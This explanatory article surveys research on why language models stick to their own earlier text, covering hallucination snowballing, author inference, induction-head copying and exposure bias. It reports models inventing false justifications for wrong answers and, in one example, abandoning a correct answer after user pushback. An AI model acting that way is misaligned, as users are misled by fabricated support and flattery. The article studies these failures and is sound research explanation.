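# Why next-token prediction favors consistency with whatever text precedes it

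## What does it mean for a language model to stand by its own earlier text?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Before writing each word, the model behind a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude reads the conversation so far, including its own replies, so its earlier words affect its later ones. This influence is sometimes too strong. After making a false statement, a model will often support it with further false statements that it rejects when asked about them in a new conversation.

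Consistency pressure is the tendency of a model's next words to agree with text already in its context (everything it reads before a prediction) beyond what the truth or the task supports. It occurs when the earlier text is wrong or irrelevant to the question and the next words follow it anyway. It excludes agreement that the task calls for, such as closing a letter formally after a formal opening, or keeping *n* even throughout a proof that defines it as even.

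### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position *t*. A separate, simpler procedure then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. Higher values shift probability towards less likely tokens, and zero amounts to greedy decoding. The program appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats.

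Suppose the network gives "Yes" 52% and "No" 47%, and samples "Yes". The text for the next step then contains "Yes" but nothing to show that "No" was almost as likely. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes this as a lottery that collapses to a single token, which every later step inherits. Ordinary generation also never deletes tokens, so a mistake can only be corrected in the text that follows it.

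The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so the penalty is far larger for a confident wrong prediction than for an uncertain one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss. The result is a base model, which will continue any sort of document. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), data on which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

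A conversation with an assistant reaches the network as one long transcript, in which special markers called role labels show whether each passage belongs to the user or the assistant. The network writes what follows the last marker. Since the transcript is only text, whoever controls it can also write in the assistant's turn. Text that someone else has put there for the model to continue is called a prefill. In one experiment in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) put a request for a politician born in New York City in the user's turn, put the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton" in the assistant's turn, and had the model continue.

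### The snowballing study

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set listed twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible.

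All the questions in each set have the same right answer, chosen so that a wrong answer comes with a specific claim that anyone can check. A model that wrongly calls a prime number composite will usually offer factors, and a model that wrongly finds a route will list the flights. GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

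Both models nearly always answered first and explained afterwards. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. People often answer in this order too, but they can think before speaking, whereas a model that opens with "No" has had only one pass through the network to work out the answer. Theory gives a reason to expect that first answer to be a poor guess. William Merrill, one of the co-authors, had shown with Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve only highly parallel problems in a single step. Tracing routes and testing for primes fall outside that class once the problem is large enough, unless some standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

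The guesses were indeed poor. ChatGPT got 39.87% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%, where a coin would have managed half. GPT-4 mostly said "No" when the answer was yes and "Yes" when the answer was no, so a general fondness for one of the two words cannot account for its errors. Every wrong answer came with a justification. Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claim from each justification and put it to the same model in a new session, as a short question of its own: is 10733 divisible by 3, or is there a flight from city K to city G? They called a false claim a snowballed hallucination if the model then rejected it. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood.)

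| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claim later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claim later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 of 500 | 125 (36.9%) | 374 of 500 | 346 (92.5%) |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 (64.1%) | 435 of 500 | 323 (74.3%) |
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 (96.6%) | 442 of 500 | 417 (94.3%) |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. (The paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator questions, but 98 of 153 is 64.1%, which would lower ChatGPT's average to 66%.) The differences between the sets matter more than the averages. On the flight questions, which contained all the relevant facts, both models rejected nearly all their false claims. On the prime number questions, ChatGPT rejected little more than a third. The runs used greedy decoding, but the rates were similar at temperatures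 of 0.6 and 0.9.

### Newer models

In the conference version of the same paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. When they repeated the test in March 2024 on updated versions of the two original models, GPT-3.5 rejected 91% and GPT-4 93%, and both still got most of the questions wrong.

Yang and Jia measured how often a model takes back a wrong answer unprompted. They collected wrong answers from three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B) and kept only those that the same model contradicted when asked directly, for instance about where a politician it had named was born. They then had the model continue from its wrong answer. The retraction rate ranged from 1.5%, for OLMo on questions about the children of celebrities, to about 26%, for Llama on questions about people's birthplaces and professions.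 Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length before answering, because those often take back a step midway.

Evidence from stronger models is less direct. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and others, and required a citation for each factual claim. Unsupported claims became more common in later turns on law, medicine and research questions, but rarer in coding, perhaps because the follow-up questions grew narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared later, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models conditioning on their own mistakes. They may well be right, but they did not ask about the references separately, and a model that had learned a wrong detail about a court case in training would also repeat it.

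*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces more than 70% to 90% of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses, some of them wrong and others misleading after more information arrived. Larger models do not seem to avoid this problem. In one family of open models, Chakrabarti found that a fabricated claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be fabricated in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in a larger one.

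### What the snowballing design leaves open

The 2023 result suggests, but does not quite establish, that GPT-4 had the right information about 13 and 9677 and wrote the false factorisation only because it had already written "No". The check removed the earlier answer, but it also replaced a hard, open task (explain why this number is not prime) with an easy, closed one (is this number divisible by 13?). A model can be bad at finding factors and good at testing them even when it is under no pressure of any kind. *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2024) reports that FLAN-T5-11B was the least factual of the tested models when writing statements but the best at checking them.

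A smaller worry about the check is that the right reply for the prime numbers was always "No", so a model that tended to say "No" would look well informed. ChatGPT's 37% shows that it had no such general tendency, but the design doesn't rule one out for GPT-4.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the question the same and changing only whether the model can see its earlier answer. The researchers asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked each question again, sometimes with the model's first answer in the transcript and sometimes with "xx" in its place. In between, the model saw advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, which was blanked out on some trials. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its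 answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and the advice blank, it never changed. A model's own answer adds no evidence about a city's latitude beyond what the question offers, so this difference closely fits the definition of consistency pressure. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its earlier answers just by copying them. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still using the question. The tendency to stay consistent is therefore limited, and the model often abandons earlier text when the truth is obvious.

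Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, changed a single token of a model's earlier text and measured the effect on its next answer. In 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, he fixed the first answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" as either Yes or No, then asked something else about chess. He defines coupling as the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a first "Yes", minus the same log-odds after a first "No". Across 3,600 pairs of questions, the fixed answer shifted the next one, although nobody had asked the model to be consistent. In the main version of the test, the model plays an adult taking an opinion survey. Some of the shift may therefore be good prediction of such people, since a real respondent who calls chess a sport probably does differ from one who does not. Armstrong also ran a version with an ordinary assistant prompt to check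 the result.

### Ignorance, and agreement with the user

Lack of knowledge is one of two other causes that produce similar text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess when uncertain because training and grading reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and that errors already arise in pretraining wherever a model cannot tell false statements from facts. Snowballing shows that this account is incomplete but does not refute it, and the 2023 data contain both kinds of error. GPT-4 falsely wrote that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, and it gave the same answer when asked separately. Zhang and colleagues rightly did not count this as snowballing. The 214 prime numbers for which ChatGPT failed to reject its own false factors belong in the same category as the Smith error.

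The other cause is agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) records Claude 4.5 correctly naming Mars as the Red Planet, then switching to Venus after the user says that most people disagree. Consistency pressure would have kept the model's first answer. The two pressures can act in the same conversation and partly mask each other's effects. When the advice in the latitude experiment contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model gave contrary advice about two and a half times the weight that Bayes' rule would justify, and supporting advice roughly the correct weight. They take this as evidence of two separate mechanisms, and the visible-answer effect is hard to explain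 as deference, since the user had expressed no view.

In *PHRBench* (2026), a test of 18 models on science and coding questions, a false statement in the prompt lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average compared with a true one, and by 16.9 points for GPT-5.2. The models had not written those statements, so a drive to defend their own claims cannot fully explain the loss. Some of it may come from deference to the person asking, and some from the influence that earlier text has on a model regardless of who wrote it.

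Zhang and colleagues suggested two reasons why a model continues its own error, but tested neither. The first is that models train only on correct preceding text. This matches the exposure-bias explanation, in which a model learns to predict from other people's text but then has to write from its own, errors included. The second is that published writing omits the drafts in which its authors changed their minds. This fits the coherent-document explanation, in which most documents are consistent, so a network that predicts them accurately must predict that an author will stand by earlier claims. Later writers have added a third reason, the simulator view. On this view, a base model can continue any of the speakers in its training text, and post-training settles it on a character called the Assistant. A model that has just written a false claim then goes on writing as the sort of speaker who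 would have made it.

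## Why does predicting human-written documents reward sticking to earlier claims?

Pretraining scores a network only on how well it predicts documents that people have already written. Knowing the truth improves the score only when it helps predict the author's words. If a document contains a false statement, the network scores best by giving high probability to whatever the author wrote next, which is rarely a correction. The coherent-document explanation is based on this observation.

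People who write something false usually believe it or want their readers to believe it, so the next few sentences usually support the claim. Writers who notice a mistake tend to delete it before publishing. As a result, false statements in published documents are followed by supporting reasons much more often than by retractions.

Training with log loss teaches the network this imbalance. Suppose authors retract a kind of false statement with frequency q, and the network gives retraction the probability r. Its average loss is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r), which is lowest when r = q. If authors retract 3% of the time, a network that gives retraction 3% scores better than one that gives it 50%, even when a retraction would be welcome. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. At each position in a text, the lowest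 possible average loss equals the uncertainty in the documents themselves, and the network reaches it only when its probabilities match those of the documents.

### Averaging over authors

Training documents have many kinds of author, and a predictor that picks up clues about the author can predict the next words better. The best possible prediction is a weighted average:

P(next | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next | a, text)

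The sum runs over kinds of author, a. P(a | text) is the probability that an author of kind a wrote the text so far, and P(next | a, text) is the probability that such an author would continue with the given words. By Bayes' rule, the weight P(a | text) is proportional to P(a), the share of such authors in the training documents, times P(text | a), the probability that they would have written this text.

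Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this formula, with "concepts" in place of authors, to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A concept might be the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which usually moves from name to nationality to occupation. They assumed that one concept governs a whole document, and in tests on artificial data that structure was crucial to learning from examples in the prompt. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply a version of the formula to dialogue, where the hidden variable is the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals.

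The formula applies even if a network doesn't contain a list of authors. It describes the best available predictions, and the network's predictions get closer to them as its loss falls.

### A worked example

Suppose a set of training documents discusses whether 9677 is prime, which it is. Nine in ten authors are careful and the rest are careless. The rates below are invented.

| Author | Share of authors | Writes "not prime" | Share once the text contains "not prime" | Then retracts |
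|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 47% | 5% |
| Careless | 10% | 50% | 53% | 1% |

Asked about 9677 with nothing else in its context, the best predictor gives "prime" a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. If it samples its answers, it will write "not prime" about one time in ten. After that answer, the weight of the careful authors is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and that of the careless authors is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.095, gives 47% and 53%. The probability of a retraction is then 0.47 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.01, or 2.9%.

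A predictor that retracted more readily would have a higher loss. The best predictor loses 0.19 bits on average at this point in the text (using base-2 logarithms). A predictor that gave retraction a probability of 50% would lose exactly 1 bit whatever the author did, about 0.8 bits more than the best predictor. One that went back to "prime" with the 90.5% probability of its fresh answer would lose about 3.1 bits more than the best predictor, so pretraining most strongly discourages the behaviour that a user would want most.

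Although its probabilities match its documents perfectly, this predictor gives the right answer only nine times in ten in a new conversation and almost never takes back a wrong one. The example doesn't explain GPT-4's first error, because under greedy decoding this predictor would always write "prime", whereas GPT-4 usually wrote "No". The limits on what a transformer can work out in one step explain that error better.

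### Commitment and author inference

The formula makes a retraction less likely for two reasons. Any given author tends to stand by a claim (commitment), and the claim also changes the estimate of who is writing (author inference).

In the example, the low chance of retraction comes almost entirely from commitment to the earlier claim. If the predictor ignored the clue about the author and kept the original 10% chance that the author is careless, it would give retraction a probability of 4.6%. Author inference lowers that only to 2.9%, but it has a larger effect on claims about other numbers. If the document moves on to a different number and each type of author errs at the same rate as before, the chance of an error is 9.5% with no earlier text and 29% after one "not prime", because the author is now probably careless. A second error would raise the probability that the author is careless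 to 92%, while a correct answer would lower it to 37%. Commitment to the claim about 9677 has no bearing on a different number, so a rise in unrelated errors is a sign of author inference.

Chakrabarti found that one fabricated claim makes another more likely, which fits this pattern. A hard topic would produce the same result, since it makes all the claims in an answer more likely to be wrong.

The model's "not prime" was a sampled token and did not come from anyone's false belief. Andreas (2022) explains in *Language Models as Agent Models* why this makes no difference to the text that follows. Suppose a model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must now predict the other beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient. No such belief guided the text before that word, but the later text reads as if one had. Kang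 and colleagues draw a related conclusion about text generated from a short description of a person. Two runs from the same description will invent details that are consistent within each run but incompatible with each other. Kang and colleagues do not count this as a model error, because each run has narrowed the range of possible people in a different direction. A chat model that defends a claim in one conversation and rejects it in the next behaves in much the same way.

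A real model might do something simpler than compute the ideal weighted average. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model selects the single most probable source and ignores the rest. If so, one sampled word could make a reliable model unreliable. In the example, the careless author is slightly more probable after "not prime", so the chance of a retraction would drop from 2.9% to 1%, and the chance of an error about the next number would rise from 29% to 50%.

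### Do models infer who is writing?

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of statements A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with nothing to identify the authors. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for A-type articles, the network generated A-type statements 89% of the time.

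The trained network's articles matched the mix of authors in its training data. About a third fit an A-type author, about a third fit a B-type author, and 36% mixed the two sets of beliefs. Next-token prediction therefore makes a network only as consistent as the people who wrote its training text, so a network trained on muddled authors would reproduce their confusion.

Some evidence suggests that real text works similarly. Andreas describes an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network learned to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the verdicts of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit's value by hand made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. In another experiment, Stephanie Lin and colleagues tested language models on TruthfulQA, a set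 of questions that people often get wrong. The models answered about 38% truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt introduced the speaker as a careful professor, and under 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts included facts relevant to the questions, so the change must have come from what the prompt implied about the speaker. With the ordinary prompt, larger models did worse than smaller ones, which fits the theory if larger models imitate common misconceptions better. Later work found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size.

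Language models can also match the skill level of the preceding text. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, cite findings that Codex, an early code-writing model, was more likely to write poor or insecure code when the code in its prompt was poor.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, tested whether models group truthful authors together. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on the internal state of Alpaca, a small post-trained model, to predict whether the model would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully. The classifier scored about 65% before the model began its answer, modestly better than guessing.

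Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions in TruthfulQA and tested it on others. Because the questions share no facts, any improvement should reflect a general shift towards imitating truthful speakers. An automated judge rated 39% of the answers truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on the same amount of ordinary question-answering data brought no improvement. These figures probably overstate the shift, because Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve simply by learning to deny things. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error.

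Their arithmetic experiment bears more directly on snowballing. They invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning, and trained small transformers from scratch on equations by named authors, some mostly right and others mostly wrong. When the truthful authors were a group that was right about nearly every operator, the transformer correctly predicted that an author who had been right about three operators would be right about a fourth. It didn't when each author was right about different operators. In the first case, classifiers could also recover both the true and false answers from the transformer's internal state, whichever kind of author it was imitating. They recovered the true answer with at least 92% accuracy, against less than 48% for a control. So a transformer can work out the right answer and still write the wrong one because the wrong one fits the author.

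That would explain how GPT-4 can reject its own factors in a new session, but the explanation has two gaps. In the arithmetic experiment, a label identified the author, so the network did not need to infer the author from the text. Joshi and colleagues also studied only falsehoods that people actually write, such as popular misconceptions, whereas the model made up "9677 = 13 × 745" itself.

### Tracking a hidden source

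In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied how precisely networks carry out this kind of inference. They trained small transformers on symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all of them by Bayes' rule after each symbol, as the author formula does for authors. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities inside the trained networks and could read them off with a simple linear formula.

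In one experiment, a network was trained on sequences in which many different histories imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The network represented these histories differently even though its training scored only its next-symbol predictions. The distances between its internal states closely matched the distances between an ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

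*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar structure in full-sized language models. The researchers gave six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training, and could decode the ideal observer's beliefs from the models' internal states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant part of the internal state with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information. But the models needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle on good predictions, which is much longer than most chat replies. This may understate how quickly a model can infer what kind of author wrote a text, because the models had to learn each letter process from scratch, while pretraining includes many examples of careful and careless writers. *The Shape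 of Beliefs* (2026) reports comparable results for base models, which have had no post-training, though only for numerical data.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary prose. A small language model wrote the text while the researcher nudged it in one of eight directions, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A second network, trained only on this text, learnt to track the nudges. A linear readout of its internal state identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for guessing. The network therefore detected a hidden influence from statistical traces in the text, which inferring an author also requires, although an artificial nudge is much simpler than an author.

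Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of human dialogue. A model that has learnt the true mixture of speakers should give human replies about the same probability as its own. The base models did, but the post-trained models gave their own replies a much higher probability. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation. If so, author inference should be weaker in a chat model than in its base model, while commitment could be just as strong. However, neither this experiment nor the others in this group measured retractions.

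### Copying and word association

A simpler explanation does not involve authors. Transformers contain components called induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text has reached "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated random text. A model might therefore repeat a false claim merely because it appeared earlier in the text.

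This effect can be very strong. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. For *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on 100 million words of Wikipedia and gave it the same sentence several times. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even when the sentence consisted of random words, and further copies raised it more. Under greedy decoding, the model repeated the same sentence until the end of its output, although only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text repeat the one before.

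Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has learnt a shortcut that human writing does not justify. The 90% figure alone does not show this. Writers rarely start the same sentence twice, but when they do, as in a song or a legal form, they probably finish it the same way, and a good predictor should expect that. The loops are better evidence, because the model has to start the sentence again as well as finish it. Their conclusion is also supported by what happened when they gave the model extra training that penalised repeated sentences. It repeated itself much less without predicting ordinary text any worse, so accurate prediction evidently did not require so much copying.

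At least some of a model's agreement with its earlier text therefore goes beyond what its training documents warrant, so the coherence of those documents can't explain it. Researchers still disagree about what causes the loops. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some blame repetition in the training text and others blame copying circuits in the trained network, but nobody has compared a broad set of independently trained models on one measure.

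Copying can also override a better answer that the network has partly computed. Halawi and colleagues gave eleven models, eight of them base models, classification examples with systematically swapped labels. GPT-J, a base model, classified new cases correctly 37% of the time after swapped labels and 66% after correct ones. Switching off the later layers raised the 37% to 48%, so those layers were making its answers worse. The researchers traced part of the lost accuracy to attention heads that attend to the earlier false labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between swapped and correct labels by 39% on average.

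Some of GPT-J's behaviour here is sensible. A person who saw "sport" and "animal" consistently swapped in forty examples might conclude that the writer was using the words in a new sense, and do the same. Random labels follow no such rule, and they did about half as much damage.

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, extend the argument from copying to word association. They measure how much certain input words, not necessarily adjacent, raise the probability of certain output words. In their account, a model outputs a false statement when the preceding text is more strongly associated with it than with the true one. One case they list is snowballing, in which a false premise or repeated wrong answers strengthen the association with a false continuation. They present this part of the paper as intuition and do not test it.

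One example is hard to explain by saying that the model infers what the text's author would write next. Researchers asked a model to name a successful singer born in New York, and added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*. This made the model more likely to answer Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even though an author who wrote that sentence would be giving a reason to rule him out. The model apparently responded to the film's name but not to the word "never".

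Snowballing, however, is hard to explain by copying. When GPT-4 wrote that 9677 equals 13 × 745, neither factor was in the text for it to copy. Word association explains this error better, since "not prime" often comes before "can be factored into", and that phrase almost always comes before a small number. It explains the flight questions less well. Zhang and colleagues assigned letters to the cities at random for each question, so training text could not have taught the models to associate particular cities with each other. To back up its "Yes", a model still had to put together something that looked like a route between the two cities in the question. The even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues is also evidence against pure copying, as the previous section explained.

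The two accounts may partly describe the same process at different levels. Riechers and colleagues show that induction heads can help a network identify its source. In their toy example, the training documents come from two sources, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka, and the network can tell which it is reading by attending to earlier tokens. Copying would then be one way a network infers an author, and the overshoot in Xu's loops would occur because this method is crude. Researchers can now separate copying from the rest of a model to some extent. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying component, which copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. Running the snowballing test on such a model with the component disabled would show how much of the effect depends on copying.

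### Forums, drafts and transcripts

One objection is that human text contains a lot of disagreement and correction. People on forums often tell each other they are wrong. Transcripts of speech keep the false starts an editor would cut, and some drafts and revision histories end up online.

Most disagreement on forums is between different people. When a new post begins, the formula makes a new estimate of who is writing. A good predictor will therefore expect contradiction after a change of speaker and consistency within one speaker's text. Andreas points out that product reviews are similar. Reviewers often contradict each other about the same product, but a single review is usually consistent. So a network trained on forums learns to predict that other people will correct errors, which does little to make a model correct itself partway through its own answer.

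Transcripts and drafts are a better objection, because in them people correct their own errors. They change the size of the effect in the formula but not its direction. Suppose that in a set of recorded lessons the careful speakers take back 40% of their errors and the careless ones 8%. After "not prime", the probability of a retraction would be 23% instead of 2.9%, and the speaker would still be more than three times as likely to continue without retracting. A model that always chose the most probable continuation would never retract unless authors took back at least half of their errors. The formula predicts that a model that samples would occasionally retract, and Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in a few cases.

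A network can also infer the type of document from its style. Hesitations and half-finished sentences suggest a transcript, where corrections are fairly common, while polished paragraphs suggest an edited text, where they are rare. Adding more transcripts to the training data would mostly teach a network to predict corrections in transcripts, rather than in the polished paragraphs that chat assistants write.

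The weak point in this reply is its main premise, which isn't quantified. Andreas says only that individual documents are "mostly, locally" coherent, and the retraction rates in the worked example are made up. Measuring the real rate would be laborious, because it means finding the false statements in a large sample of text and checking what each writer did next. Counting phrases such as "I was wrong" gives only a rough idea, since it misses errors that nobody retracted.

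The formula is also most reliable where the training documents contain many similar passages. Many people have written defenses of popular misconceptions, so a network has good evidence of how such texts continue. But hardly anyone has written the false claim that 9677 is 13 × 745, and log loss in pretraining did little to determine what a model should predict after a mistake that no human author would have made.

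## Does training only on human-written text leave a model unable to recover from its own errors?

During pretraining, a network never continues its own writing. Suppose a training document reads "9677 is prime" and the network gives most of its probability to "not" after "9677 is". The network gets a high log loss, but its next prediction still follows the document's real words, "9677 is prime". When someone uses the model, the program appends "not" and the network continues from there. According to the exposure-bias explanation, a network that has only continued other people's text has had no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

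### Where the idea comes from

Researchers call this kind of training teacher forcing, because the true text replaces the learner's own attempt at every step. Two papers described its dangers in 2015, when most text generators were recurrent neural networks, the predecessors of transformers. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) argued that one wrong token can put a network in a situation unlike any in its training data. The network then has no good basis for its next choice, so an early mistake can quickly grow. A few months later, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model sees human-written data in training but none of its own output.

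Both groups trained the network partly on its own predictions and reported better output on tasks such as image captioning and sentence translation, measured by how closely the output matched a reference text. Neither paper is about models that defend false claims.

### Learning by watching an expert

The mathematics of exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. A program that learns to steer this way may copy the expert well on the road and still fail after drifting towards the verge, because the expert never drifted there, so the recordings don't show how to get back.

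*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the training documents.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard result on how errors grow. If a learner's average error rate is ε in the expert's situations, then over T steps of acting on its own it may make up to εT² more mistakes than the expert. If errors did not spread, the number would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 extra mistakes instead of 0.1.

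In the worst case, one early error leads to errors at every later step. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never errs at any later step in the expert's situations. Its average error rate in those situations is 0.001 over 100 steps. But if a wrong first step leaves it permanently in unfamiliar situations where it always errs, it makes 100 mistakes one time in ten, or 10 on average.

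Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula, due to Matti Kääriäinen, for one sequence-prediction task. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε + 1/2

The same formula describes a running record of whether a count is odd or even, where the learner works out each entry from the previous one. After one mistake, every entry is wrong until a second mistake flips the record back.

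| Steps (T) | Errors do not spread (εT) | Odd-or-even record | Upper bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

(All rows use ε = 0.001.)

The odd-or-even record resembles snowballing more than the car does. After the first mistake, the learner handles nearly every step correctly, given the entry before it. The later entries are wrong only because they agree with an earlier wrong one. So mistakes can accumulate even when the learner is never in an unfamiliar situation.

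Ross and colleagues prove a better bound, uTε, for some tasks. Here u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. If the expert can get the car back on the road in a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the bound for 100 steps falls back to 0.1.

In text, the value of u depends on who counts as the expert. A fact-checker who took over after "9677 is not prime" would correct the error, but the writers whom pretraining imitates would usually defend it. Training a model on more of these situations therefore helps only if the person demonstrating the response corrects mistakes.

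### Does every long answer go wrong?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a simpler argument in a 2023 post. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are doomed in long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument and disputes it.

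The usual form of the argument assumes that errors are independent, that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that nothing repairs a mistake. If errors are independent, an early error has no effect on later ones, so LeCun's formula describes a model without exposure bias. The expected number of errors is e × n, which grows linearly with length, as in the εT case. The exponential appears because the formula counts an answer as a failure after a single wrong token.

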